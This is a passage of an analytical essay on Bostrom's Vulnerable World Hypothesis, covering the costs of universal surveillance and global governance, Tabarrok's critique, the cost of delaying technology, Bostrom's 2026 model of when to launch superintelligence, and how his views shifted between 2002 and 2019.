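The claim is true only if GDP is measured at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. With about 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, the system would have cost about $1.08 trillion a year. That was about 0.8 per cent of world GDP at purchasing power parity (roughly $135 trillion), but about 1.2 per cent at market exchange rates (about $88 trillion). Market rates are better for judging the cost of cameras and computer chips, whose prices are similar everywhere, and purchasing power parity is better for the wages of local officers. Bostrom is right that the world could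 afford the system by either measure.

Some countries might not be able to afford the system. In Burundi, GDP per person was below $300, so the system would have taken around half of the country's income. Since a gap in one country's coverage could be fatal to the rest, richer countries would have to pay for the poorer ones.

The cost also depends on how often the software raises false alarms. Suppose 8 billion people wear tags and an officer needs five minutes to deal with each alarm. One false alarm per person per month would occupy about 2.8 million officers working eight hours a day, and one per day would occupy about 83 million. Paying those 83 million officers $20,000 a year each would cost about $1.7 trillion in wages alone, well over the budget.

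Bostrom thinks the system might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many crimes, which would reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. He gives no estimate of these savings. He also expects people to trust one another more if they know that others cannot easily cheat them.

### How it might come about

Bostrom imagines two ways people might come to accept the Panopticon. They might drift into it as surveillance becomes cheaper and more convenient, until one more step completes the system. Or a particular danger might frighten governments into a crash programme to build it.

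Without universal monitoring, Bostrom writes, frightened governments might instead imprison anyone they judged, from unreliable indicators, to have more than a 1 per cent chance of trying to destroy a city. He expects that the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter after easy nukes had ruined a few great cities.

Even that ratio would be hard to achieve. Suppose there are 8,000 plotters among 8 billion people, and a test identifies all of them but also wrongly flags one innocent person in 1,000. Imprisoning everyone flagged would put 8 million innocent people in prison, 1,000 for every plotter. Reaching a hundred to one would require an error rate of one innocent person in 10,000, and 800,000 innocent people would still go to prison. Bostrom mentions milder versions, in which governments bar suspects from buying certain equipment, or make only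 people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear the tags.

Surveillance is less important for the other types. In the scenario where global warming is worse, governments can fine polluters afterwards, and it does no great harm if a few escape. A Type-2b vulnerability that involved rapidly growing criminal gangs might need much closer monitoring. For Type-2a, surveillance at home could make things worse, because the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were good at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda. But Bostrom allows that better monitoring might make arms treaties easier to verify.

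### Global governance

Bostrom thinks Type-2a vulnerabilities require global governance, because a government can attack its neighbours however well it polices its own citizens. In the safe first strike scenario, a global authority could order every country to dismantle its nuclear weapons, and carry out inspections as intrusive as necessary to make sure nobody rebuilt them. It could also keep some weapons itself, to use against a country that tried to rearm.

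Some Type-1 vulnerabilities would need global governance as well. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, every country would have to stop its own citizens from doing it. If each of 195 countries had a 99.9 per cent chance of succeeding over ten years, the chance that at least one would fail would be about 18 per cent. Bostrom compares a country that refused to monitor its people, even because its constitution protects privacy, with a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

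The authority could be one country instead of a world government that everyone has agreed to. Bostrom writes that it would "theoretically be satisfactory", so far as the vulnerable world hypothesis is concerned, if one superpower became dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. This would be quicker than negotiating a treaty. He adds in a note that if any country were this powerful, a weak form of global governance would presumably exist already.

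A country close to such dominance would give its rivals a reason to attack before it got there, which is a Type-2a vulnerability. Bostrom does not discuss this danger here. Sears (2020), in *Existential security*, warns that treating threats to human survival as national security matters could make them worse, and proposes a policy that aims to protect humankind as a whole. A superpower acting alone would probably put its own security first.

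The table matches the four routes to the four types of vulnerability. Most of the entries follow Bostrom's discussion. However, he says little about how to stabilize a Type-0 vulnerability, and the column on restricting technology is inferred from his general remarks about delay.

| Type | Restricting technology | Changing motives | Preventive policing | Global governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Type-1, easy nukes** | Buys time for a defence | Helps mainly while few people can use the technology | Essential | Needed if any country refuses to police |
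| **Type-2a, safe first strike** | Buys time for an agreement | Could help, since few governments are involved | Unclear, and may do harm | Essential |
| **Type-2b, worse global warming** | Buys time for a substitute | Helps in a narrow range of cases | Ordinary enforcement is often enough | Needed if countries leave the costs to others |
| **Type-0, surprising strangelets** | Helps if people suspect the danger | No direct effect, since nobody intends harm | Little use unless people know what to forbid | Can enforce caution, but not reveal the danger |

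Bostrom claims that extremely effective policing and global governance together would stabilize most vulnerabilities, so people could safely keep inventing even if the hypothesis is true. But he concedes that one remedy might interfere with the other, and that leaders with vast surveillance powers might be more inclined to make foolish decisions, which would make a Type-0 disaster more likely.

### Why not wait for the danger?

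Bostrom doubts that people would have time to put these measures in place if they waited until they had found a black ball. He points to nuclear weapons as evidence. Everyone accepted that nuclear war was a real danger, and getting rid of most of the weapons would have saved money, because the world spent well over $10 trillion on them by his estimate. Yet several decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.

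Bostrom doubts that civilization can safely rely on governments to try harder when the danger is greater, and notes that a more dangerous technology might also give them stronger reasons to cheat. He acknowledges that the Montreal Protocol protected the ozone layer. But countries take years to negotiate a treaty and set up the institutions to enforce it, and by the time one reluctant country agrees, another may have changed its mind.

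A surveillance system would also take many years to build, but governments might have only hours or days to act after a warning. Bostrom imagines that a leading laboratory published a paper last week, and that a blogger is now explaining how anybody could use the result for mass destruction. If governments had to keep the danger secret, they might need the system before the public knew why.

Bostrom suggests building the system in advance but using only a small part of its capacity. He recognizes that this would create the conditions for what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", a tyranny that someone could switch on. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who warned in 2013 that such a system would be hard to dismantle and too powerful a tool in the wrong hands.

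Bostrom offers two replies. Engineers might reduce the danger through "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must approve before the system operates, and each official sees only the information they need. Computer scientists have already developed methods of this kind. For example, police can compare encrypted lists of phones that were near several crime scenes and learn only the numbers that appear on every list. Doing this for continuous video of everyone would be much harder.

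He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic. Whether the careful project reduces the risk of tyranny depends on how likely the panic is. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a crisis that leads to a crash programme, and half of such programmes end in tyranny. The risk of tyranny is then 5 per cent, and a careful system with a 3 per cent risk would lower it if it made the crash programme unnecessary. If the chance of a crisis is only 4 per cent, the risk without the careful system is 2 per cent, and building it would raise the risk.

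A surveillance system kept on standby might also have undiscovered faults. Bostrom writes in a note that such faults might become apparent only after a period of normal operation. If the system had never been used at full strength, people would first rely on it in an emergency, when a single failure might be fatal.

### A reason, but not a verdict

Bostrom says his argument gives a *pro tanto* reason to strengthen surveillance and global governance, meaning a reason that others may outweigh. He lists several that might. Despots could use the system to prevent rebellion, an intolerant majority could impose its views on everyone, and people who knew they were being recorded might become timid and conventional. A harmful ideology could also capture a world government. He says he spends little time on these drawbacks because they are well known, not because he thinks them unimportant.

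He also says that the strength of his reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. If that probability is 10 per cent, and the system would prevent devastation nine times out of ten, it would lower the chance of devastation by 9 percentage points. Whether the system is worth having depends on how that reduction compares with the chance that the system itself would lead to tyranny. Tyranny may be worse than devastation, since civilization might recover from losing 15 per cent of its people but might never escape a world tyranny.

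The argument supports only the ability to suppress what nearly everybody condemns, such as destroying a city. But that ability would be hard to limit to such acts, because a camera that can recognize someone making a bomb can also recognize someone attending a forbidden meeting. Whether the authorities used cameras that way would depend on the law and who was in power.

### Would a world surveillance state be safer?

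Maxwell Tabarrok's essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that the Panopticon would probably increase existential risk. He notes that governments have come much closer than individuals to causing the devastation Bostrom describes. By his figures, the Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10 per cent of the world's people, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly 20 per cent of Cambodia's.

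Tabarrok argues that a world government would have to stay in power to prevent disasters, so it would suppress dissent, look for scapegoats, and block inventions that might strengthen its opponents. It would also want nuclear weapons and powerful artificial intelligence, two of the technologies people most fear. And a government may not use its power to solve a problem. Many states could already stop subsidizing fossil fuels and wasteful farming, but do not, because the subsidies benefit well-organized groups.

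A commenter replied that extreme surveillance might be necessary only for a dangerous period. Tabarrok answered that this helps only if there is a reliable way to take the powers back, and that Bostrom does not provide one. Bostrom's structured transparency partly answers this, because it would make the system harder to abuse, but it would not make the system easier to abolish.

The case against the Panopticon is strongest while nobody knows whether a black ball exists. Once someone had found an easy way to destroy cities, the alternative to surveillance might be the destruction of hundreds of cities, and many people would then accept a considerable risk of tyranny. But Bostrom thinks people may have to build the system before they know, which would mean accepting that risk when they have the least evidence that they need to.

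Tabarrok also proposes an alternative. He assumes that every black ball has an antidote, another invention that removes the danger, as cheap vaccines might for an engineered disease. If so, people should invent as widely and as fast as they can, because this makes the antidote more likely to arrive before the danger or at the same time, and shortens the gap if the danger comes first.

The odds in this model are poor. If people draw the balls one at a time in random order, each antidote has a 50 per cent chance of coming before its black ball. With ten such pairs, the chance that all ten antidotes come first is about one in 1,000. If people drew a tenth of the balls at a time, the chance of safety would rise to about 55 per cent for each pair, but only to about one in 400 for all ten. Safety would therefore depend almost entirely on surviving the gaps between black balls and their antidotes.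 Faster progress would shorten the gaps, but a commenter pointed out that a defence must be deployed as well as invented. The defence may have to work everywhere, all the time, against a weapon that may have to work only once.

### Did Bostrom recommend the Panopticon?

Tabarrok wrote that, if Bostrom is right, giving the hypothesis even a small probability requires watching and controlling everyone on Earth. Several commenters thought this exaggerated Bostrom's position. One replied that Bostrom calls universal surveillance necessary only in the case of a biological weapon that could kill billions after a single use. Tabarrok admitted that he had been "a little sloppy", but pointed to the summary of policy implications at the start of Bostrom's paper. There Bostrom says that a general ability to deal with inventions that suddenly "democratize" mass destruction would require real-time surveillance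 of the whole world.

The commenters are right about the text, which describes what a general capacity would require without saying that people should acquire it. But Tabarrok's reading is understandable, because a policymaker who read only the summary would learn what surveillance could achieve and almost nothing about its drawbacks.

They also disagreed about whether surveillance would be necessary even then. Tabarrok argued that vaccines, protective equipment or stronger immune systems could stop an engineered pandemic. The commenter answered that a Type-1 vulnerability, by definition, devastates civilization by default, so such protection must already have failed. But vulnerabilities can close, so people would need surveillance only until they developed a good enough defence, or permanently if no defence was possible.

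Cremer and Kemp worry more generally about "response risk", the danger that people who study existential risk will recommend measures that do more harm than good. Ćirković is more sympathetic to Bostrom in a 2025 comment in the journal that published Bostrom's paper. He thinks Hobson and Corry (2023) misunderstood Bostrom in *Existential security*, because Bostrom's measures would increase the potential for totalitarianism only in proportion to the size of the threat. This fairly describes what Bostrom intended, but governments would have to judge the size of the threat, and those that wanted more power would have a reason to exaggerate it.

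Bostrom advises people who want to act now to start with partial measures in the fields where black balls seem most likely. In biotechnology, governments could track important materials and equipment, require suppliers to check who their customers are, and run background checks on staff in certain laboratories. Research funders could ask whether the results would help terrorists. Tabarrok also thinks moderate international policing of the riskiest technologies could bring some easy gains, and he cites nuclear weapons as a technology that agreements and monitoring have restrained. But Bostrom warns that partial measures cover only some of the dangers, perhaps temporarily, and that fundamental changes in policing and governance may be the only general protection. Tabarrok opposes those changes because he thinks the resulting government would be a greater danger than the inventions it was meant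 to control.

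## What does it cost to wait?

Most of the milder measures that Bostrom recommended only gain time. Waiting does harm if the delayed technology would also have saved lives. How much harm it does depends on whether one counts only the people now alive or everyone who might ever live.

In 2002, Bostrom considered the argument that, because many people very much want not to die and would like the chance to become posthuman, a good future should contain as many as possible of the people alive today. On that view, a delay long enough for nearly all of them to die first would lead to what he called a shriek, a future that lacks much of what is desirable. Even a smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years later would be a major existential risk, unless people found ways to extend life or widely adopted cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them. He added in a footnote that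 the deaths of 150,000 people a day worldwide, or about 55 million a year, would then be part of a disaster already under way. But he did not endorse the premise, which he said raised a profound problem about value that he would not try to resolve.

### "Astronomical Waste"

In "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom (2003) began with the energy that stars pour into empty space. An advanced civilization could use it to support people, so every year without space settlement is a loss of possible lives. He estimated the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own:

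1. The supercluster has about 10^13 stars.
2. Machines built around each star could perform about 10^42 calculations a second.
3. Simulating one human mind takes about 10^17 calculations a second.
4. The supercluster could therefore run 10^13 × 10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^38 minds at once, or 10^38 lives per century if each lasts a hundred years.

A century has about 3 billion seconds, so each second of delay loses about 3 × 10^28 lives, which Bostrom rounds to 10^29. For people who doubt that computers could host minds, he made a lower estimate that assumes 10 billion biological humans around each star, which still gives a loss of more than ten trillion lives a second.

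These numbers seem to favour the fastest possible progress, but Bostrom drew the opposite lesson. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people can change the date of settlement by only years or decades. Suppose a settled future would last *L* years, each equally valuable, and humanity has a chance *p* of achieving it. A delay of *D* years that raises this chance by one percentage point breaks even when

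(*p* + 0.01)(*L* − *D*) = *pL*, so *D* = 0.01*L* / (*p* + 0.01).

Since *p* + 0.01 cannot exceed 1, *D* is at least a hundredth of *L*. If the future would last a billion years, even a ten-million-year delay is worth accepting, which matches Bostrom's figure. He concluded that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for standard utilitarians. EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* notes that later writers often use the phrase for the loss from extinction, although Bostrom coined it for the loss from delay.

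Bostrom reached a different conclusion for people who think their obligations are mainly to those who exist or will exist anyway. If none of the 6 billion people then alive could live to see space settled, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of them. He thought this would be a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty or disease. But if they had even a 1 per cent chance of living that long, they could gain billions of years of life. They would then have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe.

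### The bleeding world hypothesis

Bostrom compared these standpoints in *Superintelligence* (2014). An impersonal view counts everybody equally, including people whose existence depends on present choices, while a person-affecting view gives special weight to people who already exist. He thought the person-affecting view gave more reason to hurry with dangerous technologies, because nearly everyone now alive will otherwise be dead within a century. In the book's last sentence, he calls reducing existential risk our principal moral priority, at least from an impersonal and secular perspective.

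In an endnote to the 2019 paper, Bostrom gave the cost of delay a name. The bleeding world hypothesis is that the world is losing potential value at a significant rate. He offered five examples of conditions under which it could be true:

1. Someone judging the situation cares a lot about existing people, who are dying of old age and other natural causes and losing the chance of much better lives.
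2. They care a lot about present suffering that more advanced technology could prevent.
3. Something unrelated to human choices, such as natural disasters, has a substantial chance of destroying civilization before it reaches technological maturity.
4. Physics that nobody yet understands would let people start fast-growing processes that create value, such as a cascade of new universes full of happy inhabitants.
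5. Other superintelligent beings, who can greatly affect what the person cares about, are impatient for humanity to make some advance and will soon lose interest in it.

Nobody disputes that people are dying and suffering, so the first two conditions depend only on how much weight one gives to those deaths and that suffering. Anyone who gives them a lot of weight has a reason to be wary of every proposal to slow technology, because each year of delay means more deaths and suffering that technology could have prevented.

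The third condition is a factual claim, and asteroids, at least, are too rare to support it. Bostrom's 2002 paper gives a rate of about one collision every 500,000 years with objects at least a kilometre across. A ten-year delay therefore adds about a 1 in 50,000 chance of such a collision, and many of those would not cause extinction. The last two conditions seem too speculative to base a policy on.

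### The 2026 model

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) worked out what the person-affecting view implies for a technology that might kill everyone or end ageing. He compared developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and noted that 170,000 people die every day. He left the impersonal view for later work.

The simplest version of his model compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. The average person has about 40 years left without it. He assumes that with it, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, that is, when *x* is below 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives,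 the limit would be 33 per cent.

A better version lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40) and *m*₁ the rate after it (1/1,400). The risk starts at *p*₀ and falls at a continuous rate *r*. A launch after *t* years gives the average person an expected

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*)(1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁

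years of life. The first term counts the years people live while waiting. The second counts the years after a successful launch, multiplied by the chances of living until the launch and surviving it. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, this is about 19 per cent, whatever the starting risk. The table gives some of Bostrom's results.

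| Share of the risk removed each year | 5% starting risk | 20% starting risk | 50% starting risk | 80% starting risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 14 years |
| **10%** | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 9 years | Wait 14 years |
| **50%** | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |
| **90%** | Wait 8 months | Wait 1.3 years | Wait 1.7 years | Wait 1.9 years |

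Long waits are best only when the risk is high and research reduces it slowly but steadily. The results are sensitive to the assumptions. With a 50 per cent starting risk that falls by 1 per cent a year, it is best to launch now. If people value each future year 3 per cent less than the one before, it is best to wait 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, it is again best to launch now.

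Bostrom then assumed that safety research would speed up for a year or so once the system existed, because researchers could test the real thing. Under this assumption, the best strategy is often to reach the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He added that old, ill and poor people have more reason than others to want an early launch, since they have less to lose and less time to wait.

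People would risk less by waiting for a superintelligence if doctors could slow ageing without one. Bostrom imagined that people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 per cent within five years. Waiting 50 years would then carry a smaller risk of death than waiting ten years does now.

### Ten years for one percentage point

Suppose that launching a superintelligence now would carry a 10 per cent risk of killing everyone, and that waiting ten years would cut the risk to 9 per cent. The table uses the 2026 model to count the effects on people now alive, and assumes a future of a billion equally valuable years to count the effects on everyone who might ever live.

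| | Launch now | Launch in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| **People now alive, expected years each** | 1,260 | 1,001 |
| **All future people, expected years of civilization** | 900 million | 910 million |

People now alive would lose about a fifth of their expected years if the technology were delayed by ten years. Even if the delay removed the risk entirely, it would be worthwhile for them only if the risk today were above about 21 per cent. Reducing the risk by one percentage point justifies waiting only about five and a half months.

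The model overstates the loss of life from waiting because it gives everyone the same yearly chance of dying, although the real chance is low for most people and rises steeply with age. At a rate of 1/40, 200 million of the world's 8 billion people would die in the first year, but the actual figure is 170,000 a day, or 62 million a year. At the actual rate, about 8 per cent of the people now alive would die during a ten-year wait, instead of 22 per cent. Waiting for a one-point reduction in risk would still be a mistake, but waiting ten years would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from 10 per cent to about 3 per cent.

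If all future people count, the one-point reduction is worth ten million years of civilization, while the delay loses about nine years. On Bostrom's lower estimate of 10^23 lives per century, that is a gain of about 10^28 lives against a loss of about 10^22. The delay is worthwhile even if humanity never settles space, as long as civilization would otherwise last more than about 910 years.

From the impersonal view, the important drawbacks of waiting are other existential risks and the possibility that the delay never ends. If other dangers posed a yearly existential risk of about 0.11 per cent, ten years of waiting would cancel the one-point gain. A 1.1 per cent chance that the pause became permanent would also cancel it, because permanent stagnation counts as an existential disaster under Bostrom's definition.

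Bostrom listed indefinite delay among the ways a pause could go wrong. If the people in charge are never very old or very sick, each group may prefer to wait a few more decades, and their successors may do the same. He thought competition would probably prevent this, but saw a greater danger under a single dominant power or an international body with broad discretion. These are also the authorities best able to enforce a pause.

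### Objections to both views

A reader commenting on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have risked everything for a tiny chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. This is a strong objection to the simplest version of the model, under which people with 40 years left should accept a 97 per cent risk of extinction for a 3 per cent chance of living 1,400 years. Most people would think a generation that took this gamble had wronged its successors, but under a strict person-affecting view, people who never exist cannot be wronged.

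Another reader pointed out that living people also care about their children's happiness and want the world to continue. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch, but concern for parents favours an earlier one. He thought the wish for the world to continue belonged in the impersonal analysis he had set aside, which he admitted he might never complete. He also said he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, though it might be part of a more plausible view.

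Some readers defended the focus on people now alive. One cited falling birth rates and a survey whose participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked directly. These are some evidence of what people care about, but they don't show that people are right.

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström described Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. The description is partly fair, because when Bostrom lets the decision-maker speed up development as well as pause afterwards, the best launch date is often years earlier than his default date. But Bostrom also recommends waiting in many high-risk cases, and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Häggström worries that politicians might take the paper literally, as he had worried about an older argument of Bostrom's.

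The impersonal view also has uncomfortable implications. If reducing risk by one percentage point justifies a ten-million-year delay, it justifies asking some 400,000 generations to live and die without the technology. They would give up much longer lives so that other people are more likely to exist, and many philosophers deny that failing to create a happy person harms anybody. Bostrom argued in 2003 that people who aren't utilitarians can also accept his conclusion, because it follows from other theories that add up value across people and treat all times alike. But someone who doesn't think value should be added up across people has no reason to accept it.

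A compromise between the two views is difficult because the living hardly count if their interests are simply added to those of 10^28 possible people. Bostrom suggested treating the person-affecting view as a caucus in a "moral parliament", an imaginary assembly in which rival moral theories have delegates. A caucus of the living would keep its votes no matter how many future people the other side represented, and might bargain for a shorter delay or for more spending on medicine during a long one.

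## What changed in Bostrom's view between 2002 and 2019?

In both *Existential Risks* (2002) and *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asked what people should do about inventions that could ruin civilization. The table compares some of his phrases from the two papers.

| | Bostrom, 2002 | Bostrom, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| **The disaster** | "humankind as a whole is imperiled" | "the death of 15 per cent of the world population", or anything as bad |
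| **Giving up all invention** | Without technology, the chance of avoiding existential disaster would "be nil" | "a non-starter" |
| **Giving up one line of work** | "delay as much as possible" the development of biological weapons | "forego particularly perilous directions of advancement" |
| **The order of inventions** | "the sequence in which feasible technologies are developed" | "protective technologies should come before the destructive technologies" |
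| **How long the danger lasts** | "a period of vulnerability" | The world may become "permanently vulnerable" |
| **Why control fails** | "lots of autonomous powers and relatively limited surveillance" | "Limited capacity" for preventive policing and global governance |
| **Who might do it** | "rogue nations", hate groups and "lone psychopaths" | "the apocalyptic residual" |
| **Surveillance** | Pursue it "as vigorously as possible" | A "pro tanto reason" to strengthen it |
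| **Superintelligence** | "getting superintelligence early is desirable" | A race to build it could create "unwanted risks for civilization" |

### What stayed the same

In both papers Bostrom rejected ending all invention because that would itself be an existential disaster. In 2002 he thought people probably could not stop even one technology with large commercial potential, and stopping all of them would be harder still, but he did not argue separately that a general halt was impossible. In 2019 he wrote outright that a general halt was unrealistic.

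Bostrom also continued to think that the order of inventions matters. In 2019 he included public health work and better air filters in the protective work that people should favour. He also suggested pursuing differential technological development by strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons. A treaty that some states break can still slow a weapon's development, which is all the principle requires, so he could doubt that bans are completely effective and still want stronger ones.

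Surveillance and international control were part of Bostrom's answer in both years. In 2002 he wanted an international framework that would share the cost of reducing existential risk fairly among all people. In 2019 he accepted that one dominant superpower could in theory be enough to prevent devastation, and added that the ability to prevent it need not include the ability to do so "using only fully legitimate means". This is milder than his 2002 position, which called the use of force a responsibility in an extreme case, because in 2019 he was describing what would be enough to contain the danger, not recommending it.

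### Early forms of the 2019 ideas

Several of Bostrom's 2019 ideas were already present in rougher form in 2002. He had feared a period of vulnerability between the first dangerous nanobots and a defence against them, and he later wrote more generally of vulnerabilities that open and close. The clearest forerunner is his 2002 remark that it would be extremely hard to make a ban watertight "in today's world", with its many independent powers and limited surveillance. Those became two of the three features of the semi-anarchic default condition. The third, the wide range of human motives, was implicit in his warning that psychopaths and hate groups might get hold of nanobots.

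Three of the four types of vulnerability have forerunners in the 2002 paper too. Nanobots that a small group could release are a Type-1 danger. Bostrom also cited an argument that nanotechnology would reward whichever state struck first, which matches the "safe first strike" type. His 2002 list of dangers included accidents in physics experiments, such as the creation of strangelets. He worried less about any particular accident than about the fact that physicists keep discovering strange phenomena that nobody predicted.

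Bostrom suggested appointing a public watchdog that could order reviews of hazardous experiments in advance, because existing reviews often relied on the integrity of researchers with a personal stake in going ahead. By 2019 he expected less from such measures, calling extra caution and risk assessment "a weak and limited strategy" for general protection. In a note, he also doubted whether people should want more caution across the board.

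Type-2b, in which many small harms add up to a disaster, has the fewest precedents in the 2002 paper. Bostrom listed runaway global warming last among the ways intelligent life might come to a sudden end, and hoped that technology could counteract it. The closest match to Type-2b is the evolutionary whimper in his appendix, which nobody intends and perhaps only a single world authority could prevent. In 2019 he again looked to global governance, which could compel every country to do its part.

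Other people had expressed the general idea much earlier. The EA Forum's wiki entry on the vulnerable world hypothesis suggests that Bertrand Russell put forward an early version in a speech to the House of Lords in 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. According to the entry, nobody defined the idea precisely or analysed it rigorously before Bostrom did. His own remarks in 2002 also largely lacked that precision and rigour.

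### What moved

The disaster that Bostrom wanted to prevent became much smaller. His 2019 standard covers any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, which still includes only some of the catastrophes that *Endgame Philosophy* lists as falling short of the 2002 standard. The Black Death might qualify, because it may have killed about a fifth of the world's people. Slavery on a large enough scale might also qualify, but the world wars and COVID-19 would not. Bostrom remarked in a note that even the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 were "insignificantly small-scale" by his standards. They killed about 3,000 people, and 15 per cent of the world's population is now about 400,000 times that number.

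The lower threshold makes his argument relevant to people who do not share his hopes for a posthuman future, because they can object to the deaths of a billion people without a theory of humanity's potential.

He also became less confident that a defence would arrive. In 2002 he warned that in biology, defence might not always keep pace with attack, but his plan for assemblers required countries to control the technology only until they had a reliable defence against nanobots. In 2019 he accepted that some weapons may have no possible technological defence, which would leave people vulnerable for as long as they could make those weapons.

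Permanent control has to be much more reliable than temporary control. A 1 per cent yearly risk of a breach may be tolerable for ten years, but governments would have to cut it to about 0.01 per cent to have the same chance of success over a thousand years. An emergency agreement between governments might achieve the first figure, but the second would probably require permanent institutions.

The largest change is in how Bostrom treated weak policing and weak international institutions. In both years he believed that these weaknesses make bans hard to enforce fully. In 2002 he mostly took them as given, writing that the limited enforceability of bans "restricts the set of feasible policies from which we can choose", and he recommended influencing the order of inventions instead. In 2019 he called them "Achilles' heels of the contemporary world order" and asked what it would take to remove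 them, starting from the danger and looking for institutions that could contain it. But even in 2002, one of his reasons for promoting surveillance was that it would make regulations easier to enforce.

His advice about particular technologies became blunter. In 2002 he asked for delay, but in 2019 he told researchers not to work on biological weapons or laser enrichment of uranium at all. The advice on enrichment seems to conflict with his 2002 view of technologies with "large commercial potential", because the technique has a commercial use. However, he expected it to make nuclear power only slightly cheaper, which may not count as large potential. He could also advise researchers to abstain without predicting that all of them would.

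A note in the 2019 paper goes further. It concerns an imagined case in which the Manhattan Project's leaders would have wanted humanity to wait ten years while physicists checked whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom added, "And if 10 years, why not permanently," but didn't develop the thought. Ten years of study would have removed the worry about the atmosphere, so the only reason to wait longer would be that the world was better off without the bomb.

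In 2019 Bostrom also no longer recommended early superintelligence. He treated it as a possible source of Type-2a danger, although he gave AI a useful role in the High-tech Panopticon, where it analyses the recordings. This does not show that he had rejected his earlier recommendation, since he wrote little in 2019 about which major technology should come first.

The technology that concerned him most had also changed. In 2002 the misuse of nanotechnology topped his list, but in 2019 he mentioned atomically precise manufacturing only in passing, and most of his practical advice was about biology. He already seems to have had such worries when he spoke with Open Philanthropy (2015), an American grant-making organization. Its notes of the conversation list his concern about speeding up development in some areas and discuss bioengineering under that heading. The shift to biology may partly explain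 why his later advice was more specific. Nobody had built an assembler in 2002, but by 2019 laboratories could buy DNA synthesis machines, and governments could decide who was allowed to own one.

### What Bostrom has said about his own views

In the 2019 paper, Bostrom identified just one change from 2002. He wrote that the principle of differential technological development originally focused on existential risk, and that he was now applying it to lesser catastrophes as well. This is slightly inaccurate, because his 2002 definition referred to hazards from technology in general, although that paper was about existential risks.

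Bostrom discussed the hypothesis with Chris Anderson, the head of TED, shortly before publishing the paper. According to the transcript on Amara, a subtitling website, he called it an attempt to think about a "structural feature of the current human condition". This suggests he was concerned more with how the world is organized than with any particular invention.

His fullest restatement is *How vulnerable is the world?*, an essay by Bostrom and Matthew van der Merwe that the magazine *Aeon* published in February 2021. They again dismissed a halt to all invention as unrealistic, and said such a halt would itself be a catastrophe, though they didn't use the word "existential". They left out differential technological development and the advice about laser enrichment. The targeted restraint they still supported was mainly regulation, such as licences for amateur genetic engineering and a Biological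 Weapons Convention with more money and the power to verify that states comply.

The essay is more explicit about world order. Bostrom and van der Merwe wrote that by effective global governance they meant a singleton, a word Bostrom had not used in his 2019 argument. They thought a world government, a sufficiently powerful hegemon or a highly robust system of cooperation between states could each count as one, and took no position on which would be best. This range makes the demand less drastic than the word may suggest, and is consistent with Bostrom's 2005 note, which allowed for a singleton without a central government.

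An essay for general readers leaves a lot out, so the omission of differential development is only weak evidence that Bostrom thought it less important. Still, he and his co-author devoted most of their discussion of remedies to policing and governance. They wrote of these remedies that "none of this seems very appealing," then listed the dangers of despotism and a single point of failure. In 2002 Bostrom had acknowledged in a footnote that dictators could abuse surveillance, but he thought it well worth promoting on balance.

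Since then he has spoken mostly about artificial intelligence. *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning* (Al-Sibai, 2025) reported that some of his ideas about superintelligence were changing as the technology came closer. After he published his paper on when to launch a superintelligence, Exame's *Todos morrem mesmo* ("Everyone dies anyway", 2026) described him as a thinker who had inspired pessimists about AI and was now going in the opposite direction.

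Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk* also portrays him as changing course. It quotes an interview with Steven Levy of *Wired*, in which Bostrom called himself a "fretful optimist" and said that everyone will probably die if nobody builds superintelligence. Levy objected that later generations carry on after ordinary deaths but not after extinction. Bostrom answered that he had been very concerned about extinction, but that his new paper addressed the separate question of what would be best for people now alive.

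This is a reasonable reply, because in 2002 he had already described the cost of delay to living people without accepting that it should decide the matter. The journalists who see a reversal are comparing his recent position with *Superintelligence*, his 2014 book about the dangers of superintelligent machines. Compared with the 2002 paper, it looks more like a partial return. Both times he saw a strong reason to want superintelligence sooner, but the reason changed from protecting humanity from nanotechnology in 2002 to saving living people from ageing in 2026. He was also much more open to waiting in 2026.

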